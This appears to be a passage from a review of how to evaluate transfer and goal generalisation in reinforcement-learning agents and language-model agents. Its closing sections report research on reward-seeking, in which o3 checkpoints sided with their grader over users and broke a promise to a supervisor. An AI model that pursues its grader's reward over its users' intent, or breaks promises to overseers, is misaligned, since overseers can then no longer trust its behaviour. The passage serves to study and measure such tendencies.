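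**An agent trained on the test task** shows how much return was available. With this agent as the expert, researchers can put the score on a scale from random to expert:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{J - J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{expert}} - J_{\text{random}}}$$

The transferred agent scores $(6-2)/(8-2)$, or 67%. *A Minimalist Prompt for Zero-Shot Policy Learning* (2024) uses this scale with a separate expert for each task. *Agentick* (2026) uses hand-written programs as its experts. They can get the positions of objects directly from the game, but some still don't reach the best possible return, so an agent can score above 100%.

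*Tape* (2026) divides by the expert's score without subtracting the floor. This makes little difference when random actions earn almost nothing, but it would matter a lot in Heist. If an expert scored 9 there, Keshari's held-out return of 3.00 would be scored as 33%, which looks like partial transfer. With the floor subtracted, it would be −3%. *Tape* does require researchers to remeasure the expert's score whenever test conditions, such as episode length, change.

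**Comparing the agent with a policy from the nearest training task** shows whether the agent did more than repeat an old behaviour. Suppose a robot trains at target speeds of 1, 2 and 3 metres per second, and its reward on each step is 1 minus its error in speed. On a test at 2.1 metres per second, a policy that learned only to run at 2 earns 0.9 per step. An agent that also earns 0.9 may not have used the new target. *Model-Based Transfer Learning for Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2024) runs single-task policies unchanged on other tasks to decide which tasks are worth training on. The same measurements could provide this comparison.

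Researchers should pick the nearest task from its description, before they see any test returns. Picking whichever old policy does best on the test task gives a tougher comparison, but it uses information that the transferred agent didn't have. In the table, the policy from the nearest task reaches 58% on the normalised scale. The transferred agent's return is 4 above the floor, but training on many tasks added only 0.5 of that.

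## Whether the agent learned the intended goal

An agent can do well in all of these comparisons and still have learned the wrong goal. On a new task, it may fail outright, succeed by pursuing the goal its designers intended, or competently pursue a different goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation. When the two goals lead to the same actions, the last two outcomes look identical.

### Moving the coin

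The best-known test uses CoinRun, the platform game in which the coin is always at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) trained PPO agents to play it from the screen image. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which also ends the episode. For the test, the researchers moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach and left the rest of the game unchanged.

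The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. This happened consistently across training runs.

Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure separately, because a low average return would not have shown which had occurred. Agents that died or got stuck lacked the skill to finish the level, while those that reached the end without the coin had the skill but pursued the wrong goal. Since an agent can also touch the coin by accident, they measured how often agents touched a coin they couldn't see. Even agents trained only on ordinary levels missed the coin less often than this baseline implied, so the coin had some effect on their behaviour.

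*CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same problem, trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. The agent beat its baseline by only 3.63%, and that margin may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A second agent did learn to go for the coin, but it kept learning on the moved-coin levels, without reward information, so this isn't zero-shot transfer under Kirk and colleagues' definition.

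Training on a huge number of ordinary levels didn't prevent the problem, but agents went for the coin much more reliably when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in 2% of the training levels. An agent that always runs to the end loses at most 10 points of reward on each of those levels, or at most 0.2 per level averaged over all of training, and this small loss was enough to change what the agents learned. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with the training coins spread evenly over the last 20% of the level, and their agent then collected coins anywhere in the level.

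It's hard to say in advance how much variety in training an agent needs to learn the intended goal. In a maze game where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, Langosco and colleagues' agents learned to go to that corner. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agents still relied on location until the region was quite large.

### Why ordinary held-out levels can't show the difference

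Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, describe the problem formally. They call the intended goal $R$ and the goal that resembles it in training the proxy goal, $\tilde R$. A level $\theta$ is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended one:

$$\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

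Here $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ when the reward function is $R$. In an ordinary CoinRun level, the best way to reach the end is also the best way to reach the coin, so an agent that seeks the end scores as well as one that seeks the coin. Testing on more held-out levels narrows the confidence interval around their score but doesn't distinguish the two agents. Comparing them with a random policy's score or an expert's doesn't distinguish them either, because those policies play the same levels.

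Including a few test levels that distinguish the intended goal from an alternative may not be enough to show which one the agent learned. If 1% of levels have the coin in an unusual place, a test on 100 levels has a 63% chance of including at least one such level, but a single missed coin looks like an ordinary mistake.

Rare levels also have little influence on training. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that perfectly pursues only the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best return could produce it. If this policy loses 0.8 on each distinguishing level, its average loss rises to 0.8 when every level after deployment is distinguishing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general version of this result, which establishes that training could produce such a policy but not that it will.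 Langosco and colleagues found in experiments that it sometimes does.

Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return on a level. If an agent ignores the coin, an adversary that looks for high-regret levels will keep moving the coin until the agent learns to follow it. They prove that if training gets within $\epsilon$ of the smallest possible worst-case regret, the agent's average return is within $\epsilon$ of the best for any mix of the available levels. In their grid-world experiments, agents trained on randomly sampled levels pursued the proxy. Agents trained with existing regret-based methods did so less often, but didn't always learn the ideal policy.

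This guarantee holds only if the level generator can produce the distinguishing levels and the reward function is correct in them. A designer who has both can also test the agent on those levels, and probably should even after training on regret.

### Separating the cues

A useful test has to separate cues that appeared together in training. Moving the coin separates it from the end of the level, but the agent might still be following either of two rules, "move right" or "go to the wall at the end". Langosco and colleagues ran further experiments to distinguish these rules and found more support for "move right". The agent's critic network had learned a different proxy, which depended on location.

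In another experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze was then offered a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this was a mistake depends on what the designers wanted, because the training rewards fit "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" equally well.

Sometimes the return doesn't reveal that an agent learned the wrong goal, even when the test separates cues that coincided in training. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to collect keys and open chests, with a reward only for each chest. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so every key was worth having. In the test, keys outnumbered chests two to one, and the agents routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys only delayed the reward. An undiscounted return could be unaffected by this habit, but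 a record of what the agent picked up and when would show it.

Langosco and colleagues also define goal misgeneralisation formally. It occurs when an agent's return is low and its path is more probable under a mixture of agents that pursue some reward than under a mixture of arbitrary policies. They could calculate these probabilities in a small grid world, but this is usually impractical. In practice, researchers guess a plausible proxy, which for a language model might be reward itself, and count how often the agent pursues it. They can therefore miss a proxy that nobody thought of.

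### Goals that survive fine-tuning

An agent that starts fine-tuning already has a goal from earlier training. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies what happens to that goal. The agents learned with PPO to reach an object in small mazes, receiving a reward of 1 for reaching it and −0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. The object was a cross, diamond, plus or ring, in red, blue or black.

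Brown and Young first trained 12 agents, one for each object, for 3 million steps. They then fine-tuned copies of each agent on every red or black object for another 3 million steps, which gave 96 more agents. A further 190 agents had a decoy object in the maze during some of their training.

To find out what an agent had learned to pursue, Brown and Young put it in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some of which had an unfamiliar colour or shape, and ran 100 episodes for each pair. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though training had never rewarded them for choosing between the objects in these pairs. Brown and Young then used three-quarters of an agent's pairs to give each object a score. Excluding near-ties, these scores predicted the agent's preferred object in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

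Shape usually mattered more than colour, but this depended on the object. Crosses had the strongest influence and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. The agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, while the agent trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds. These results are therefore consistent with the agent that chose the yellow gem over the red line.

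Agents often kept pursuing old goals after training on new ones. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross learned to go for crosses, but still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross pursued red things even more, but learned to value crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of two goals could change the agent's final preferences considerably if the goals shared a feature, but made little difference if they shared none.

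### Predicting the agent's preferences

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model called latent policy gradients. It assumes that an object's value to the agent is the sum of the values of its features. Training on a goal raises that goal's value to a fixed level, $1/\tau$, and then stops. If the goal has features $\phi$ and current value $v$, a set of underlying weights $w$ changes to

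$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1/\tau - v}{\lVert S^\top \phi \rVert^2}\, S^\top \phi$$

The matrix $S$ makes some features easier to learn than others, and the feature values are the entries of $Sw$. If all features are equally easy to learn, the goal's colour and shape each receive half of the missing value. With a fixed level of 2 and initial values of 0, the results are:

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
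|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the values of blue and diamond do not fall, so the old goal is still worth as much as the new one. In the third row, red already supplies half of the red cross's target value, so the value of the cross shape rises less. The red diamond is then worth 2.5 and the red cross 2, so the agent would tend to choose its old goal when both are present.

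Brown and Young fitted 57 parameters for the full model, shared by all 298 agents. They compared the model with simpler methods using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far predicted probabilities are from the observed ones, so lower values are better.

| Prediction method | Error, fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents, fitted to single-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
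| Ignores the order of training | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Uses only the last goal | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Gives every outcome equal probability | 0.368 | 0.378 |

The last goal alone was a much worse guide than the whole training history. The order of the goals added little on average, though it mattered in some cases. The model can also predict the effects of fine-tuning using data from agents that were never fine-tuned.

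The experiment covers one algorithm and one kind of network in very simple mazes, with one run per training sequence, so any one agent's result could be a fluke. The general patterns are more reliable because they appear across many sequences.

### What this means for fine-tuning to a new goal

A high return after fine-tuning doesn't show that the new goal has replaced the old one. For example, if the only object in the maze is a red cross, an agent that heads for any red object earns the full return.

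An agent can perform well immediately after its goal changes and still fail to learn all of the new goal. In Brown and Young's experiments, the return often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly. For some agents, it did not drop because the new goal had a feature that they already pursued. These agents would score very well on Taylor and Stone's jumpstart measure, but a shared feature also kept agents from learning the rest of the new goal.

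A simple check after fine-tuning is to put the old and new goals in the same maze. If the agent will encounter both when deployed, its return in these mazes is also the right $J_1$ for the break-even rule. The return from mazes with only the new goal would be too high.

It may also help to include the old goal as a decoy during fine-tuning. With a red diamond and a red cross in the same maze, the agent can no longer succeed just by going for red. Brown and Young's model predicts that the value of crosses would then rise and the value of diamonds fall, though this remedy has not been demonstrated. The usual protections against forgetting may have the opposite effect, because a penalty that keeps the agent close to its old policy probably preserves its old goal as well as its old skills.

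### Certificates of generalisation

Another way to check an agent is to examine its whole path instead of only where it ends up. Subramanian and colleagues do this for inductive task families, in which a fixed rule turns each task into the next. They train a function $C(s, i)$, called a certificate of correct generalisation, on demonstrations of the first few tasks. It assigns a number to each state $s$ in task $i$, roughly like a measure of the distance left to travel. It has to meet four conditions:

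1. The value is at least 0 at every safe state on a demonstrated path.
2. Until the path reaches the goal, every step lowers the value by more than a fixed amount $\varepsilon_i$.
3. The value at the goal of one task is higher than the value at the start of the next.
4. The value is negative at every unsafe state.

Suppose a successful path starts at a value of 20 and every step must lower the value by more than 2. The path has to reach the goal within 10 steps, because otherwise the value would fall below 0. It can't pass through an obstacle, because values there are negative. This is essentially the proof of the paper's main theorem, that if such a certificate exists, every demonstrated path reaches its goal safely.

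The certificate is a neural network. A planner generates both successful paths and paths that hit an obstacle, and the network learns from them to violate the conditions as little as possible. The researchers then run each agent on unseen tasks and measure the percentage of its states that violate a condition. After a collision, every remaining step counts as a violation. They take a lower percentage as a sign of better generalisation.

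They tested the method with a simulated car, a simpler version of the car, a two-jointed arm and a seven-jointed arm. Each car agent trained on 5 tasks and faced 15 unseen ones, and each arm agent trained on 4 and faced 6. The experiments compared ten algorithms:

- four standard ones, PPO and three versions of ARS, which makes random changes to a policy's weights and keeps what works;
- PSMP and GenRL, which are designed for inductive task families;
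- MAML and VariBAD, which are meta-learning methods;
- C-Learning and HER-DDPG, which receive the goal as an input.

Agents with fewer violations solved more unseen tasks. Without obstacles, GenRL and VariBAD had consistently low violation rates, while PPO and ARS did badly throughout. With obstacles, most agents did badly, and some runs had violation rates above 90%.

Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal give more exact figures in *Certification-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, an earlier version of the work without obstacles. At the extremes, one agent passed all 15 unseen tasks with 4.83% violations, and another passed none with 92.93%. In individual examples, GenRL had 4.56% violations with the car and VariBAD had 3.57% with the two-jointed arm, while an agent with the seven-jointed arm had 26.81%.

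However, these pass counts are weak evidence for the method. In its discussion of results, the earlier paper defines a passed task as one with few enough violations, so the pass and violation counts would agree automatically. The 2026 paper avoids this problem by counting the tasks each agent solved.

### How much a low violation rate proves

The theorem covers only the demonstrations, which the planner had already labelled as successes or failures, and not the agents' paths on unseen tasks. The certificate is also a learned function, so its values from the sixth car task onwards are generalised from the first five. The link between violations and success on new tasks is therefore an experimental finding about these agents and environments.

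A learned certificate can also track a proxy for the goal. If it were trained on demonstrations from ordinary CoinRun levels, a function that falls as the agent moves right would fit all of them. On a level with the coin in the middle, that function would give a good score to an agent that ran past the coin and a bad one to an agent that turned back for it. The demonstrations, like the test levels, therefore need to separate reaching the coin from moving right.

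The score can also penalise a safe detour. Suppose a car reaches its goal safely in 12 steps but backs away from an obstacle for four of them, and the certificate's value rises each time. Its violation rate is then 33%. Another car follows the demonstrated route and hits the obstacle on step 27 of 30. Only the last few steps count as violations, so its rate could be as low as 10%. The same crash on step 3 would give a rate of at least 90%. Rates above 90% may therefore partly reflect how early the agents crashed.

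There is some evidence that the choice of demonstrations affects the score. In the earlier paper, an agent usually had more violations under certificates trained on a planner's paths than under certificates trained on paths from the agent's own algorithm. Subramanian and colleagues attribute this to the planner's paths being ideal. But an agent that took a different, equally good route would also have more violations.

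The method works only if the same action in the same state always has the same result, the task is to reach a goal while avoiding unsafe states, and entering an unsafe state ends the attempt. It also needs good demonstrations. A planner can supply these in a simulator, but they may be hard to get in a poorly understood environment.

Counting certificate violations requires running the agent on new tasks, and the same runs show whether it reached the goal. This weakens Subramanian and colleagues' case for certificates as an alternative to testing agents on large numbers of new tasks. Certificates are more convincing as a diagnostic tool. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, Subramanian explains that the type of violation can show whether an agent made poor progress within a task, transferred badly between tasks or behaved unsafely. So far, researchers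 have used certificates only to evaluate trained agents, but he hopes to use violations in training too.

*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a performance guarantee for unseen tasks. The method samples tasks, runs the policy several times on each, and calculates a lower bound on its performance on each task that allows for the limited number of runs. It then combines these into one bound that holds, with a stated probability, for new tasks from the same distribution. In ordinary CoinRun levels the coin is always at the end, so this bound could be both high and correct for an agent that always runs to the right.

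## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the agents described so far started reinforcement learning with no knowledge of the world. A language-model agent starts as a network already trained to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large amount of text. It reads a description of its task, writes some reasoning and an action, and receives the result as more text. Each exchange is called a turn and counts as one environment step.

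### What pretraining changes

The agent in the four-by-four grid failed because it couldn't tell that the goal had moved. A language model doesn't need a new type of input for this, because the designer can write "go to the bottom-right corner" in the prompt. The instruction may still leave out part of the reward, such as a penalty for slow routes.

A fresh network acts more or less at random, but a pretrained language model may do quite well before any reinforcement learning. One small model scored 67 out of 100 in BabyAI, a grid world described in text. If it scored 79 after training on something else, only 12 points could be transfer from that training. The model's own earlier score is therefore a better baseline than a random agent's score.

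*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) found that a rank-1 part of the change reinforcement learning makes to the weights accounts for most of the gain in reasoning. A rank-1 matrix is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, so a 4,000-by-4,000 matrix of this kind takes 8,000 numbers to describe instead of 16 million. This suggests that training mostly redirects abilities the model already had, though a small change in weights can have large effects on behaviour.

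### Whether an unseen task is really unseen

Researchers can keep a test task out of reinforcement learning, but they often can't tell whether it was in the pretraining text. That text may have included the source code of a game, a walkthrough or the answers to a test, a problem called contamination.

In 2025, Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a popular mathematics test, and the model reproduced the remaining 40% exactly in more than half of cases. It never did this on a test published after the model. Training with random rewards could raise its score on MATH-500, but only correct rewards steadily improved its score on freshly generated arithmetic problems. So reinforcement learning can appear to teach a model a skill when it mainly helps the model use what it has memorised.

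Comparing scores before and after training removes some of the effect of contamination, but not this part. New or private tasks, like the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3, protect against it better.

### Harder tasks in the same environment

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two models from 2024, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which have about 3 and 7 billion weights. They used five text environments:

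- WebShop, where the agent buys a product that fits a description
- SearchQA, where it answers questions with a search engine
- TextCraft, where it crafts items from Minecraft
- ALFWorld, where it does household chores
- BabyAI, where it also receives a list of valid actions at each turn

The environments date from 2017 to 2023, so text about all of them could have been in the models' pretraining data.

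The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each task several times (eight in this study), then makes the actions in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. Scores range from 0 to 100 and are averaged over eight attempts at each test task.

To test transfer to harder tasks, Xi and colleagues divided each environment's tasks into easy and hard, according to how well the 7B model did before training. These are its scores on the hard test tasks:

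| Environment | Before training | After training on easy tasks | After training on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Training on easy tasks produced between 64% and 94% of the improvement that training on hard tasks did. Much of this improvement probably comes from learning how the environment works. In ALFWorld, for example, every invalid command gets the reply "Nothing happens", and the model scored only 40.2 even on the easy tasks before training. An agent that learns which commands work can use them on hard tasks too.

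Xi and colleagues also recommend training on easy tasks before hard ones, which they say worked best in most cases. By their overall scores, this order scored highest in five of the ten combinations of model and environment. That is more than any other schedule but not most of them, so the case for it is weaker than they suggest.

### Unseen environments

Transfer to other environments was much weaker. The first row below gives the 7B model's scores before training, and the other rows show how many points it gained or lost after training in a single environment.

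| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (score) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

On average, the 7B model gained 41.5 points in the environment it trained in and 3.4 in the others, while the 3B model gained 50.7 and 3.3. Transfer varied widely between environments, as it did between tasks for the robot arm that could push buttons but not lift blocks. After training on SearchQA, the 7B model improved more in WebShop than in SearchQA, but its score in ALFWorld fell by more than a third.

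Xi and colleagues attribute the large drop in WebShop score to BabyAI's list of valid actions. They argue that the agent came to depend on the list and performed poorly without it. But the 3B model trained with the same list, and its WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4, so the list may matter but can't be the whole explanation. Xi and colleagues also don't report the spread across training runs, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

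They attribute the gain from SearchQA to WebShop to the searching that both involve. In one example, the untrained agent pasted the whole instruction into the search bar, while the trained agent searched for the key details and chose the right product. However, Selvendran (2026) found in *CO-GRAFT* that better queries contribute little to what search agents gain from reinforcement learning.

Selvendran divided a search agent's work into reasoning, deciding whether to search again, writing queries and extracting the final answer. Either the trained model or its untrained version could fill each role, which gives 16 combinations. He calculated each role's share of the gain as a Shapley value, which averages what the role adds over every order of switching to the trained model. With only two roles, for example, if trained queries add 2 points on their own and 6 once the trained model also does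 the reasoning, their share is 4. Query writing never accounted for more than 15% of the total gain. These agents were tested on question answering, not shopping, so better queries could still matter more in WebShop.

Some failures did involve queries. An agent trained in ALFWorld kept sending SearchQA almost the same search and getting the same results.

The small gains here show that a large gain in one environment is poor evidence of a gain in another. But both models are small and two years old, and frontier models now do very well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, so we can't conclude from these gains that language-model agents in general transfer badly.

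### Training in one environment after another

Xi and colleagues next trained agents in one environment and then in a second, covering all 20 ordered pairs. The agents usually did at least as well in the second environment as agents trained only there, and their performance in the first dropped little. The 7B agent trained in WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5 in TextCraft, compared with 80.9 for one trained only there. Its WebShop score fell from 86.5 to 86.3.

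By Taylor and Stone's measures, training on WebShop first gave a jumpstart of 7.1 points in TextCraft but raised the final score by only 1.6 points. These gains would hardly justify an extra training run for someone who cared only about TextCraft, and the main benefit is a single agent that can do both tasks.

Training in a second environment could also reduce transfer to a third. An agent trained on TextCraft scored 38.3 in the unseen WebShop environment, but 23.0 after further training on BabyAI. The order of training mattered too, as agents trained on BabyAI before SearchQA beat those trained in the reverse order by 15.6 points in TextCraft and 10 in ALFWorld, both unseen.

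An agent trained in all five environments in turn reached final scores comparable to those of one trained on a random mixture. Forgetting was more noticeable in ALFWorld and SearchQA, the two environments where training elsewhere had transferred least.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

The usual alternative to reinforcement learning is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example solutions. Xi and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison, so their experiments can't show whether the low forgetting came from reinforcement learning.

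In 2025, Chu, Zhai and colleagues compared the two methods directly. In one task, a model had to combine four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the new rule. In another task, the model trained on navigating streets with compass directions and had to use "left" and "right" in the test.

| Accuracy under the new rule | Starting model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
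|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation (per step) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

The supervised model had apparently learned to write the kind of answer it was trained on, whatever the prompt asked for. Reinforcement learning helped in both tasks, though only slightly in the card game. It was applied to a model that had already received some supervised fine-tuning, which Chu and colleagues found necessary to get answers in a usable format, so the two methods can complement each other.

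Later that year, Chen, Razin and colleagues found that reinforcement learning led to less forgetting for a similar or better score on the new task, and traced this mainly to the data. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own attempts, which are already fairly probable under its current policy, so a small change is often enough to favour the good ones. A solution written by someone else may be very improbable under that policy, and learning to imitate it can require larger changes. However, Xi and colleagues also cite studies in which reinforcement learning narrowed the range of problems a model could solve.

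### A prompt, some examples or more training

Users can adapt a language model to a new task with less compute than fine-tuning requires. The simplest way is to describe the task in the prompt. They can also add worked examples, which the model can learn from without changing its weights, as in in-context reinforcement learning. Language-model researchers call this "few-shot" and reserve "zero-shot" for prompts without examples. Kirk and colleagues' definition of zero-shot similarly excludes examples from the test task, because they are data from that task.

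A better prompt can sometimes replace training. In 2025, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues tested GEPA, in which a language model reads records of its attempts and rewrites the prompt to fix what went wrong. On average, GEPA scored higher than the reinforcement-learning method GRPO, with up to 35 times fewer attempts. It isn't zero-shot, because it still needs practice on the task.

Training can reduce the number of tokens an agent generates in each later attempt. When Xi and colleagues trained the 3B model on BabyAI's easy tasks, its average attempt shrank from 10.8 turns to 4.2, and from 625 generated tokens to 161. If a training run generated 50 million tokens, it would take about 108,000 attempts to recover them at a saving of 464 tokens each, not counting the computation needed to update the weights. The higher score is usually a better reason to train. Worked examples add computation to every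 attempt, because the model has to process them each time.

Training is also getting faster. The rank-1 part of the weight change grows almost linearly during training, so *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* extrapolates it from an early stage. This made training up to 2.5 times faster and kept more than 96% of the reasoning performance.

A better prompt raises $J_0$, the frozen agent's return in the break-even rule, and so reduces how much fine-tuning can add. Comparing fine-tuning with a carelessly prompted frozen model will therefore make fine-tuning look more worthwhile than it is.

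### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Training on more varied tasks is one of the main ways to improve zero-shot transfer. But it may also favour a kind of goal misgeneralisation in which the model learns to pursue whatever earns reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its output.

Reinforcement learning can spread traits that nobody meant to reward. Suppose half of a model's attempts show some trait, and 80% of those succeed, compared with 40% of the others. If training makes successful attempts more common in proportion to their reward, the trait's share rises from 1/2 to $0.8/(0.8+0.4)$, or 2/3. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) models this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If the traits of individual attempts stay fixed, the equation reduces to

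$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

Here $z$ is 1 for attempts with the trait and 0 for those without it, $w$ is the reward, and bars are averages. In the example, the covariance is 0.1 and the average reward is 0.6, so the trait's share rises by 0.17. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, the initial correlation between an internal feature and reward predicted whether the feature would become more or less common, but not by how much.

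Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

A small example shows why. Suppose a model can succeed either with a trick specific to one environment or by reasoning about what the grader rewards. The trick starts with a weight of 0.1 and reasoning about the grader starts with a weight of 0.001, and each round of training doubles both. After 12 rounds in one environment, the trick still has 100 times the weight. If the 12 rounds instead take place in 12 environments, each with its own trick, each trick's weight doubles only once, to 0.2. Reasoning about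 the grader is the same strategy in every environment, so its weight doubles 12 times, to about 4.1, which is about 20 times the weight of any one trick.

The example assumes that whatever strengthens grader-reasoning in one environment strengthens it equally in all the others. If the strengthening carried over only partly, the tricks could remain stronger. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model of the same hypothesis, found that reward-seeking requires more variety to become dominant when it is rarer at first.

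Following the user's instructions also works across environments. Variety in training would favour this strategy as much as reward-seeking, and in most language models it is probably far more common when training starts. Variety therefore favours general strategies over narrow ones, but doesn't determine which general strategy a model learns. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are about as plausible as reward-seeking itself. Van der Weij and colleagues tested their framework on several models and training setups, but a correct account of how traits spread doesn't establish that any given model seeks reward.

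### Testing whether a model follows its grader

In CoinRun, researchers separated the intended goal from the proxy by moving the coin. Separating what a language model's users want from what its grader rewards is harder, because a capable model may recognise the test. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) instead changed what the model believes.

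They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader prefers one way of writing code and that users, or OpenAI's leadership, prefer another. The other copy learned the reverse. If $f$ is a coding style, the grader gap is

$$\text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader prefers it} - \text{rate of } f \text{ when the other party prefers it}$$

A model that ignores both parties has a gap of 0, and a positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. With only one copy, the researchers couldn't have ruled out that the documents had merely drawn the model's attention to one style.

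Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning, while gaps between other parties, such as users and a fictional EU law, changed much less, so later checkpoints had not just become more obedient to authority in general.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), gives the rates at which it broke the promise:

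| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A test of the late checkpoint under the second belief alone would have made it look very honest.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method by applying it to models with known tendencies. A version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on coding tests had a grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Models trained to please a particular party sided most strongly with that party on short Python tasks.

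This is good evidence that beliefs about the grader affected what these checkpoints did, and that the effect grew during the run. It doesn't show whether the checkpoints valued reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a tendency that can vary between kinds of task. The checkpoints also lacked the safety training that a released model gets.

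The experiment also does not test the prediction about variety, because the checkpoints differ in how much reinforcement learning they had, not in how varied it was. A direct test would train copies of one model with the same amount of computation, some on few environments and others on many, and then compare their grader gaps.

The growth may not occur in every model. vigji (2026) tried to replicate it for a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, but didn't find it in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 probably had much less reinforcement learning than o3, so the two results may be compatible.

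If a model does seek reward, the remedy that worked in CoinRun may fail. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels penalised agents that always ran to the end, but varying the tasks does not penalise a model that correctly predicts its grader, because that model earns full reward on every training task.
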